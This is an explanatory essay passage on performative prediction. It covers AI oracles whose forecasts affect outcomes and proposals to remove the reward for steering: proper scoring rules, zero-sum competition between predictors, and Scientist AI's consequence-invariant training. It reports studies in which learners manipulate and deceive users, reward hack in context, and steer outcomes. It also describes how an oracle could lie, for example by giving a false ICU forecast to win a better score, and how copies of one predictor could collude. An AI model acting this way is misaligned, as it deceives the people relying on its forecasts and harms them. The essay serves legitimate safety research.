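*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* proposes removing the reward for predictability. Average squared error has two parts. One is the squared gap between the forecast and the true rate, and the other is the outcome's own variance, which no forecast can remove except by changing the outcome. If *n* cases received the same forecast *f*, and a share *s* of them had the outcome, the scorer can estimate the first part alone as

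(*s* − *f*)² − *s*(1 − *s*)/(*n* − 1)

On average this penalty is zero for a correct forecast, however uncertain the outcome. In the first county, the stable score of 0.4 would have an average penalty of zero and the false score of 0 would have a penalty of 0.04, which reverses their ranking under ordinary squared error. The founder's self-fulfilling forecasts would all have a penalty of zero, so the oracle would gain nothing by choosing one over another.

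The method needs at least two outcomes for each forecast. A court can get these from the hundreds of defendants who share a score, but the founder has only one company. The method also rewards accuracy rather than good results, so it would leave the first county's arrest rate doubled.

### Whether learners find the opportunity

Whether a forecaster would exploit its influence depends on how its developers train it. When retraining converges, it leads to a fixed point rather than the best-scoring forecast, as in the first county. Oesterheld and colleagues show that gradient descent does the same under suitable conditions.

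Hudson lists several ways a predictor could still come to exploit its influence. It might have learned to search possible answers for the one with the best expected score. It might have been trained only on historical data and then kept predicting the same way in a setting where its answers affect outcomes. Or developers might choose among several models by how well they score in use.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested the effect of selection in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*. They built two very simple environments in which a learner could improve its later scores by doing worse now, and they counted doing so as a failure.

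In the first environment, the learner predicts two random numbers. Both are zero on average, so zero is the best prediction for each. If the learner predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number is exactly zero in the next round. The false prediction adds at least 0.25 to the squared error now but makes the next round easier.

A learner trained by ordinary gradient descent made the honest predictions. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, in which many learners train side by side and copies of the best-scoring fifth periodically replace the worst-scoring fifth. In large populations, the learners often gave the false prediction, even though the loss function had not changed.

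The second environment is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which a learner plays against its own previous choice. Cooperating lowers the current reward by half a point and raises the next round's reward by a full point. The researchers trained the learner only on its immediate reward, so it should always defect. It did so when trained with REINFORCE, a standard method that adjusts a policy towards actions that earned more. Population-based training again produced cooperation, more often when populations were larger and replacements more frequent.

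Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of what each action earns, sometimes failed even without selection among learners. In three of five runs, the learner kept cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the time. A learner that usually repeats its last choice mostly cooperates after cooperating, which earns zero, and defects after defecting, which loses half a point. Its estimates then favour cooperating, because they credit the current action with a reward that came from the previous one. So a learner that developers intend to ignore the future can still act as if future rewards mattered to it.

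Krueger and colleagues proposed context swapping, in which several learners rotate through separate copies of the environment, so that when one learner makes the next round easier, a different learner benefits. This reduced failures to nearly the level of ordinary training in both tests, although with ten learners and replacement after every step, cooperation still reached 20 per cent in some cases.

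Swapping did not fix the problem in the third experiment, a simulated news site whose recommendations changed both what users liked and which users stayed. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also changed users' interests faster and further. Among equally accurate recommenders, selection was associated with larger shifts only above 60 per cent accuracy, which suggests that weak learners could not exploit the opportunity to cause them. Swapping also assumes that the copies of the environment do not affect one another, and an oracle that forecasts a national economy has only one economy to work with.

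A state could create the same selection pressure without machine learning if it let its counties use different risk tools and each year replaced the least accurate with copies of the most accurate. In the earlier example where a forecast of certain arrest had the lowest loss, this process would favor a tool that made that forecast and so increased arrests. Consequence-invariant training, which the next section covers, rules out this kind of selection.

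Krueger's learners gave up accuracy on one prediction to gain accuracy on a later one. In the bank example, the oracle gains accuracy on the same forecast it distorts, so making it ignore later forecasts would not help. Rubi and Johannes therefore distinguish a myopic oracle, which considers each forecast separately, from a "consequence-blind" one, which also ignores the effects of the forecast it is making. They think ordinary training may well produce a myopic oracle, but they know of no training method that makes a consequence-blind one more likely.

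### Evidence from language models

These experiments used tiny models, but later work has tested related behaviour in language models. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), researchers trained models to earn good ratings from simulated users, some of whom were easy to manipulate. The models learned to manipulate and deceive those users. Training also changed the models' written reasoning, which often justified the manipulation as being for the user's benefit.

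Steering may arise even without training that rewards it. In *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking*, Pan, Jones and colleagues (2024) found that a deployed model can pursue an objective with harmful side effects because its outputs change the world and the results return to it as input. In slides on this work, Pan and colleagues report that neither better prompts nor larger models solved the problem. Careful training beforehand might not be enough to prevent this behavior in an oracle that sees how its earlier forecasts turned out.

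*Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) tested frontier models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, in six tasks. Incentives built into the task, such as winning or losing a contest on a committee, changed how much the models manipulated others. Incentives that were only stated in the prompt had little effect. To test whether a model would steer, researchers would therefore need to make its score depend on the outcome, because they would learn little by telling it that accuracy earns a reward.

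None of these experiments had a model forecast an outcome that its forecast could change. They make it plausible that a capable model would use its forecasts to steer outcomes if training rewarded this, but they do not measure how readily it would do so.

### Why a forecast for each action can still mislead

The intensive care unit could ask for a separate forecast for each action, as in the Covid example. The honest answers, 20 per cent with extra care and 90 per cent without, would lead the hospital to provide the care.

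However, the oracle can get a better score by lying. If it answers honestly, the hospital provides care and the average squared error is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. If it falsely forecasts a 91 per cent risk with care, the hospital withholds care, and the oracle's correct forecast of a 90 per cent risk without care has an average squared error of only 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Nobody discovers the lie, because no patient receives care.

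Using several forecasters does not necessarily remove the reward for steering. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) describes a company that will invest in either solar or wind power. In its decision market, experts take turns revising the forecast for each option, and the company pays each expert for improving on the previous forecast of the option it chooses. Suppose the market gives solar a two-thirds chance of profit and wind a two-fifths chance, and the last expert knows that solar's chance is one third. If the expert reports this, the company chooses wind, and the expert earns nothing because they did not improve the wind forecast. If the expert also claims that wind has no chance, the company chooses solar and pays the expert for correcting that forecast. Under the quadratic score, this lie earns the expert 2/9 on average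 and leaves the company with the worse investment.

*Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2011) shows how to remove such gains by choosing actions at random. The decision maker gives every action some known chance of being taken, then divides the forecaster's score by the chance of the action taken. The table applies this to the hospital, assuming it takes the better-looking action 90 per cent of the time.

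| How the hospital decides and scores | Average penalty for honest forecasts | Average penalty for the false 91% |
|---|---|---|
| Always takes the better-looking action | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| Takes the other action 10% of the time | 0.153 | 0.147 |
| The same, with penalties divided by the action's chance | 0.25 | 0.75 |

Choosing at random is not enough unless each penalty is also divided by the chance of the action taken, as the second row shows. With that division, the expected penalty for honest forecasts is 0.9 × (0.16/0.9) + 0.1 × (0.09/0.1) = 0.25. The chances cancel, so the forecaster faces the sum of the penalties for both actions, whichever one it makes more likely, and does best by getting both forecasts right.

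Chen and colleagues also prove that no payment can strictly reward honesty about every action unless every action has some chance of being taken. Suppose the hospital would never withhold care. One forecaster believes that 90 per cent of patients would die without care, another believes 60 per cent, and they agree about everything else. The hospital never observes an untreated patient, so any given report earns both forecasters the same on average. No payment can therefore make each of them strictly prefer to report their own number.

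To meet this requirement, the hospital would have to deny care to 100 of every 1,000 patients, and about 70 more would die. It could lower the chance of denial to one in 1,000, but it would then have to multiply some scores by 1,000. Chen and colleagues prove that the decision maker's worst-case payment grows without limit as the chance approaches zero. Hudson adds that people often cannot commit to a sufficiently bad action, and that rare actions produce very little training data.

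Chen and colleagues suggest instead asking one expert to recommend an action and basing the payment on the result. The hospital might pay for each patient who survives, and it would not need to choose at random. But it would have to state exactly what it values, which Hudson considers one of the hardest parts of making AI safe. It would also reward the oracle for changing the world, which oracle designers had wanted to avoid.

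### Paying predictors relative to one another

Hudson's solution is to ask two or more predictors to forecast the outcome of each action at the same time. Each predictor's reward is its score for the chosen action minus the average score of the others, so the rewards always add up to zero. The decision maker believes the most favourable forecast for each action, then takes the action that looks best.

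The table shows the rewards for two predictors in the hospital example, where predictions are scored by negative squared error. Both predictors truthfully report a 90 per cent risk for the case without care.

| A's forecast with care | B's forecast with care | Hospital's choice | Payment to A | Payment to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | Care | 0 | 0 |
| 91% | 20% | Care | −0.50 | +0.50 |
| 91% | 91% | No care | 0 | 0 |

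Withholding care would make the outcome easier to predict, but it would improve both scores equally, so subtracting one from the other cancels the gain. If A lies alone, the hospital follows B's more favourable forecast and A loses half a point. If both lie, either can earn half a point by switching to the truth. Forecasts are in equilibrium when no predictor can gain by changing only its own. Honest forecasts are always an equilibrium, and Hudson proves that the decision maker takes the best action in every equilibrium. Hudson also proves that among rules that treat all outcomes alike, only zero-sum payments of this kind can have this effect, so developers are unlikely to arrive at one by accident.

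The theorem assumes that all the predictors know the true probabilities. In the solar company example, suppose instead that predictor B sincerely gives solar a two-thirds chance, A knows the chance is one third, and both give wind two fifths. The company believes B and chooses solar, although A has told the truth. A earns the same 2/9 as the lying expert did, and has no reason to steer the company towards wind. Hudson identifies unequal information as a problem for future work.

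Predictors could also collude. In the last row of the table, both lie and neither loses anything. Either could gain by answering honestly instead, but two copies of the same system might each reason that the other will answer as it does. Identical answers always score zero, whether they are true or false, so the scoring rule would give such a pair no reason to be honest. Hudson argues that competition still works when predictors merely form coalitions, because the others can cooperate to gain from a dishonest coalition.

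Even an honest forecast can influence the outcome if the list of actions is too coarse. For example, a diner who asks only which restaurant to choose might order a cheaper dish after reading a pessimistic forecast of the meal. Hudson shows that the decision maker can use a much finer list and repeatedly compare one half of the remaining actions with the other, so 1,024 actions take about ten comparisons.

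With several predictors, the decision maker can also get honest forecasts for some actions it does not take, by choosing at random among only the actions it finds acceptable. The hospital would then not have to deny anyone care, which Chen and colleagues' rule would require.

Hudson tested the payments on small neural networks in an environment with eight actions and eight outcomes. A simulated user with random preferences was more likely to choose actions whose forecast outcomes it preferred. The training updates deliberately included the effect of each network's forecasts on that choice, so the network could learn to steer the user.

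Networks without competition did so. Their accuracy on the chosen action rose the most, but their accuracy across all actions improved early and then fell sharply, and the user's results stopped improving. Hudson tried two kinds of competition, one against an identical copy and one between two slightly different forecasts from the same network. Accuracy and the user's results kept rising under both.

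In a second experiment, Hudson started with networks that had already learned to steer. Competition between two slightly different forecasts removed more of the steering, and did so faster, than the simpler method of no longer adjusting the network for its effect on the user's choice. Competition against an identical copy did about as well as the simpler method, because both methods adjust the network in almost the same way. Developers who control the training can therefore get much of the benefit without competition. Competition matters more for a predictor that searches for high-scoring answers by itself, which Hudson's networks were not built to do.

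## Scientist AI and answers given as sets

Hudson's payments cancel the reward for steering after it arises. LawZero, a Montreal non-profit whose scientific director is the machine-learning researcher Yoshua Bengio, wants to train a predictor without ever creating that reward. Its planned system, Scientist AI, would forecast the effects of its own answers, but its developers would never train it on a score that those effects could improve.

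### How the system models its own answers

Heitzig describes an early form of the Scientist AI plan, in which people would ask how likely an event would be if someone deleted the answer or if the answer had no effect on the world. This is close to the question a counterfactual oracle answers, and Heitzig's objection about the wrong world applies to it too. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) suggests asking instead, during training, what the probability would be if the system gave the answer *q*. The answers for many values of *q* trace out the reaction function.

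*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) turns the idea into a formal design. Its core is the Predictor, a neural network that estimates how likely a statement is to be true. The estimate is meant to match the Bayesian posterior, the probability obtained by starting with a broad set of possible explanations of the world and reweighting them by how well they fit a fixed dataset. The answer that people eventually read is a variable in the Predictor's model of the world, and the Predictor treats it as an intervention, meaning something set from outside.

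An answer can be evidence about the past as well as a cause of later events, and the Predictor has to distinguish the two. A high risk score is evidence that a defendant has earlier arrests, because the formula adds points for them. If a clerk typed in a high score by mistake, the defendant's arrest record would stay the same, but the judge might still jail him. The Predictor must treat its own answers like the clerk's error. Setting the answer to *q* can change its estimates of the future but not of the past.

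A forecast is consistent if it is a fixed point of the reaction function as the Predictor estimates it.

### Who chooses among consistent forecasts

An outer program called the Scaffold, rather than the Predictor, selects which answer to release, using criteria that its developers write down and other people can audit. Bengio and colleagues would accept several criteria, including how closely a forecast meets the consistency condition and which forecast has the lowest predicted chance of causing a specified harm. As a guardrail, the Scaffold also withholds an answer if the Predictor estimates that releasing it would raise the chance of that harm too much compared with giving no answer.

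When several forecasts meet the consistency condition, the criterion for choosing among them can greatly change the outcome. In the founder's case, forecasts of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 all meet the condition. Choosing the least harmful forecast would give 0.9 if the developers had listed business failure as a harm. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest picking the least committal forecast about the future, which would give 0.8 if that means the one closest to even odds.

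An auditable rule can still be a bad one. When no forecast is consistent, Bengio and colleagues let the Scaffold release the one that comes closest to being consistent. In the intensive care example, the closest is exactly 70 per cent, which is 20 points too low because patients don't get the extra care. Any higher forecast triggers the care and is therefore more than 50 points too high. The rule thus picks the same deadly forecast as an oracle that maximises its own score.

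The guardrail would block that forecast if doctors would provide the care without a forecast. If they would not, releasing it adds no deaths, so the guardrail lets it through. An auditor could at least find this fault by reading the rule, whereas finding a preference hidden in a neural network is much harder.

### Training that ignores consequences

Written criteria would offer little protection if the Predictor had learned to slant the estimates it passes to the Scaffold. Bengio and colleagues therefore require consequence-invariant training, in which developers may not adjust, rank or choose versions of the Predictor because of the actual or expected effects of its deployed answers. Developers may still train it to predict consequences. For example, they could penalise it for misjudging how investors would react to a forecast of 0.9, but could not reward it because its forecasts had helped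 companies succeed.

The formal definition is a symmetry. If someone relabels future events without changing the past or any of the initial probabilities, training must treat the relabelled Predictor exactly as it treated the original.

Bengio and colleagues illustrate the idea with a marker on a number line that moves one step left or right each turn. Any forecast between 25 and 75 per cent for a step to the right makes itself true. A Predictor could steer the marker to +5 by giving high forecasts whenever it is below 5 and low ones whenever it is above. But swapping left and right does not change the initial probabilities, and a Predictor that shares this symmetry must treat the two sides as mirror images. If it pushes the marker right at +3, it must push it left at −3, away from +5. It could still steer the marker to 0, which is its own mirror image, so the symmetry rules out many goals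 but not all.

### Whether repeated runs restore the loop

Ordinary retraining can go wrong even when it follows the ban on rewarding consequences. In the first invented county, the score climbed to 0.4 although the analyst never rewarded a model for its effects after deployment.

A similar loop is possible with Scientist AI. Bengio and colleagues keep the effects of a Predictor's answers out of its own training, but developers may later add those effects to a larger dataset as ordinary observations and train a new Predictor on it. They argue that this does not restore a reward for steering, because the current Predictor is trained only on data that already exist and so is not rewarded for shaping future data. They also rule out using the results of deployment to select future Predictors.

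Their argument about incentives holds if developers follow that last rule between runs as well as within them. A company that trained two Predictors and kept the one whose forecasts came true more often would reintroduce the kind of selection that led Krueger and colleagues' learners to make false predictions. Customers could unintentionally do the same by abandoning forecasters that turned out wrong.

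The loop through the data returns, but a Predictor that worked as intended could detect it because the larger dataset would include the score each judge saw. If police arrested 20 per cent of defendants whose scores were hidden from judges and 30 per cent of similar defendants whose judges saw a score of 0.2, the new Predictor could attribute the difference to the score. Without hidden scores or some other comparison, it might attribute a rise in arrests to anything else that changed that year. Bengio and colleagues suggest creating small, deliberate examples of forecasts that affect their outcomes and adding the results to the data.

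Their method of labelling data could also help with detection effects. It separates facts from claims, so that "the firm said its product is safe" does not count as "the product is safe". An arrest report would presumably enter the data as a statement by the police. The Predictor would then have to estimate whether the person had offended, and could account for how closely officers had been watching.

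However, even a perfect Predictor would not return the county's score to 0.2. The county's only consistent forecast is 0.4, so a Scaffold that required consistency would immediately release the score that the county reached by retraining, and the arrest rate would double. The guardrail could prevent this only if the developers had named extra arrests as a harm and set a low enough limit.

### What is proved and what is built

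The main theorem of Bengio and colleagues limits the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor, one that would raise the chance of a specified harm too far even with the guardrail in place. They sort possible Predictors into bands by loss, which measures how far a Predictor's answers are from the ideal ones. Let *r* be the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band when training starts from random settings, and let *c* be the largest factor by which training can multiply a band's share. The chance of ending up with a dangerous Predictor is then at most *c* × *r*.

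The proof takes only a few lines, because the hard part is showing that *c* and *r* are small. The argument for a small *r* is that serious harm would take many coordinated errors. In one example, a Predictor acting as a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot would have to wrongly approve 100 messages to each of 100 users. If 1 per cent of Predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 10<sup>−20,000</sup>.

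Bengio and colleagues call that figure illustrative, and their theorem does not assume independence. A real network's errors could easily be linked. For instance, one false belief about what jail does to people would skew the forecasts for thousands of defendants at once. The argument about *c* is that consequence-invariant training does not directly push towards dangerous Predictors. Nobody can calculate either number in practice. Tests could show that a proposed value of *r* is too low, but tests alone could not confirm that it is right.

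The safety argument also covers only harms that a single wrong answer is unlikely to cause. It doesn't cover a founder whose company fails after one forecast of 0.1, so her protection depends on the Scaffold's rule. Nor does it cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse or interactions among several Predictors.

Bengio and colleagues prove that the ideal Bayesian answers have the symmetry described above. They have not yet shown that a practical training method would have it, and they leave for future work exactly how the symmetry relates to the plain ban on rewarding consequences. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) therefore presents the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions, and proposes experiments to test those assumptions.

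Much of the system also remains to be built. The 2026 design lists what the data-labelling step must achieve but gives no finished algorithm for it. Developers would have to train the Predictor from scratch instead of adapting an existing language model. According to Fornasiere and colleagues, getting accurate answers about what would happen if the system answered *q* is an open problem. In September, *AI Safety* (2026) still described Scientist AI as a set of design requirements.

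### Reporting the smallest consistent set

Heitzig proposes that the oracle report a set of probabilities and that a fixed rule determine the set, so the Scaffold would no longer choose among consistent forecasts. Let *f*(*C*) be the probability of the event after people read the set *C*. An empty set means the oracle gives no answer, so *f*(∅) is the baseline.

If the only requirement were that *f*(*C*) be in *C*, the founder's oracle could report either 0.1 alone or 0.9 alone, so the problem of choosing between them would remain. The oracle could also report the whole range from 0 to 1, which always meets the requirement but gives her no information.

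Heitzig's stronger requirement allows for readers who narrow the answer down. An investor who reads "0.1 to 0.4" might settle on 0.3 and act on that. The operator *F* collects the results of every possible narrowing, including the one in which readers discard the answer altogether:

*F*(*C*) = {*f*(*C*′) : *C*′ ⊆ *C*}

The oracle reports the smallest set *C* for which *F*(*C*) = *C*. No matter how readers narrow such a set, the resulting probability is still in the set, and every probability in the set would result from some way of narrowing it.

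The Knaster–Tarski theorem guarantees that this smallest set exists because enlarging *C* never removes anything from *F*(*C*). Every subset of *C* is still a subset after *C* is enlarged.

1. Take every set *C* for which *F*(*C*) lies inside *C*. There is at least one, the full range from 0 to 1. Let *S* be the part that all these sets share.
2. *S* lies inside each such *C*, so *F*(*S*) lies inside *F*(*C*) and therefore inside *C*. As this is true of every *C*, *F*(*S*) lies inside *S*.
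3. Applying *F* again shows that *F*(*F*(*S*)) lies inside *F*(*S*). So *F*(*S*) is one of the sets in step 1, and *S* must lie inside it.
4. *S* and *F*(*S*) each lie inside the other, so they are equal. Any other solution is also one of the sets in step 1, so it contains *S*.

The solution is never empty, because it always includes the baseline.

The proof does not need a continuous reaction function, so it also works for cut-offs. For the court that supervises defendants at a forecast of 0.5 or more, no single forecast is correct, and the smallest consistent set is {0.3, 0.6}. Defendants miss hearings at a rate of 0.3 with supervision and 0.6 without it, but the court cannot tell from the set which rate is which, as it could from a separate forecast for each action.

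Heitzig gets a simpler result by allowing only intervals. Suppose the reaction function is continuous and never falls as the forecast rises, and that announcing a range always produces a result between the lowest and highest results of announcing a single value in it. The smallest interval then runs from the baseline to the fixed point reached by starting at the baseline and repeatedly replacing the forecast with its result. In the first county, this interval is 0.2 to 0.4. The retrained tool showed only 0.4, but the interval also includes 0.2, the arrest rate without a score.

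### The founder's answer

Repeated updating from the founder's baseline of 0.4 leads down towards 0.1. It never reaches 0.9 because the baseline is below the fixed point at 0.8, which is a tipping point.

The smallest consistent set therefore contains everything from 0.10 to about 0.26, plus scattered values up to 0.40, and excludes both 0.8 and 0.9. If the answer must be an interval, it becomes 0.10 to 0.40. Heitzig also offers an even-handed variant, the smallest consistent set that includes the baseline and every single-number forecast that would come true. For the founder, that set is 0.10 to 0.90.

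Heitzig's formula for this example assumes that people respond to the middle of a range, and that a wide range unsettles them and pulls the chance back towards 0.4. It gives these results:

| What the oracle reports | Founder's chance of success afterwards |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 40% |
| 0.4 | 31% |
| 0.10 to 0.40 (smallest interval) | 22% |
| 0.10 to 0.90 (even-handed) | 41% |
| 0.9 | 90% |

Both set-valued rules leave the oracle no choice, but the founder's chance is almost twice as high under one as under the other. By picking the rule, the designer now makes the choice that the oracle would have made. Heitzig leaves open which rule is better. In this example, the smallest interval leaves the founder worse off than if she had never asked.

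### What a wide answer costs

Suppose the founder will leave her job only if the startup has a better than even chance of succeeding. With an answer of 0.10 to 0.40 she will stay, while 0.10 to 0.90 doesn't help her decide. But the narrower answer helps her only because it leaves out a success that a confident forecast would have brought about. Heitzig defends leaving it out on the grounds that someone who starts from the baseline would not reach that outcome.

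A guardrail that used sets would face the same trade-off. Heitzig suggests that it use the highest probability of harm in the set to decide whether to release an answer, withhold it or refer the case elsewhere. With wider sets, it would release fewer answers.

Giving a range instead of a single number loses little precision when forecasts have little influence. With a baseline of 20 per cent and the slopes of 0.03 to 0.11 estimated earlier for pretrial scores, the interval would be about 0.6 to 2.5 percentage points wide. A court could use such a range almost like a single number. The ranges are wide in cases like the founder's, where a single number would most influence the outcome.

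### Reactions to answers nobody gives

Finding the smallest set requires knowing how people would react to many answers the oracle will never give. Even if the oracle used only multiples of 0.1, there would be 2,048 possible sets, including the empty one. Allowing only intervals would leave 66, plus the option of no answer. Only one of these reactions can be observed, because the founder has one company and will read one answer. Under the conditions of the interval theorem, the oracle needs only the baseline and the reactions to single forecasts, but most of those reactions are also unobserved.

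Heitzig lists this as an open question. Bengio and colleagues assume that the causes at work in past data will also be at work in the future, so a Predictor might learn about the founder's investors from how other investors reacted to analysts' ratings. But those reactions may be a poor guide to how people would treat a range of probabilities from an AI they trust. A court could test reactions directly by showing judges different scores for similar defendants, but some of those scores would have to be false.

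A small error in estimating the baseline could change the answer completely. If the interval theorem applied to the founder and her true baseline were 0.79, the correct answer would be 0.10 to 0.79. An oracle that estimated the baseline at 0.81 would instead report 0.81 to 0.90.

The missing data could also bring back a reward for steering. Heitzig proposes training the network on what happens after each reported set. But the network's estimates for unreported sets, which are never tested against outcomes, help determine which set the oracle reports. The intensive care oracle's false forecast of 91 per cent relied on the same kind of gap. As a safeguard, Heitzig would block any training signal from passing back through the choice of set. This would stop ordinary training from rewarding false estimates, but developers could still select for them by comparing several networks and keeping the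 one with the lowest error in use. An oracle that reports sets would therefore still need consequence-invariant training.
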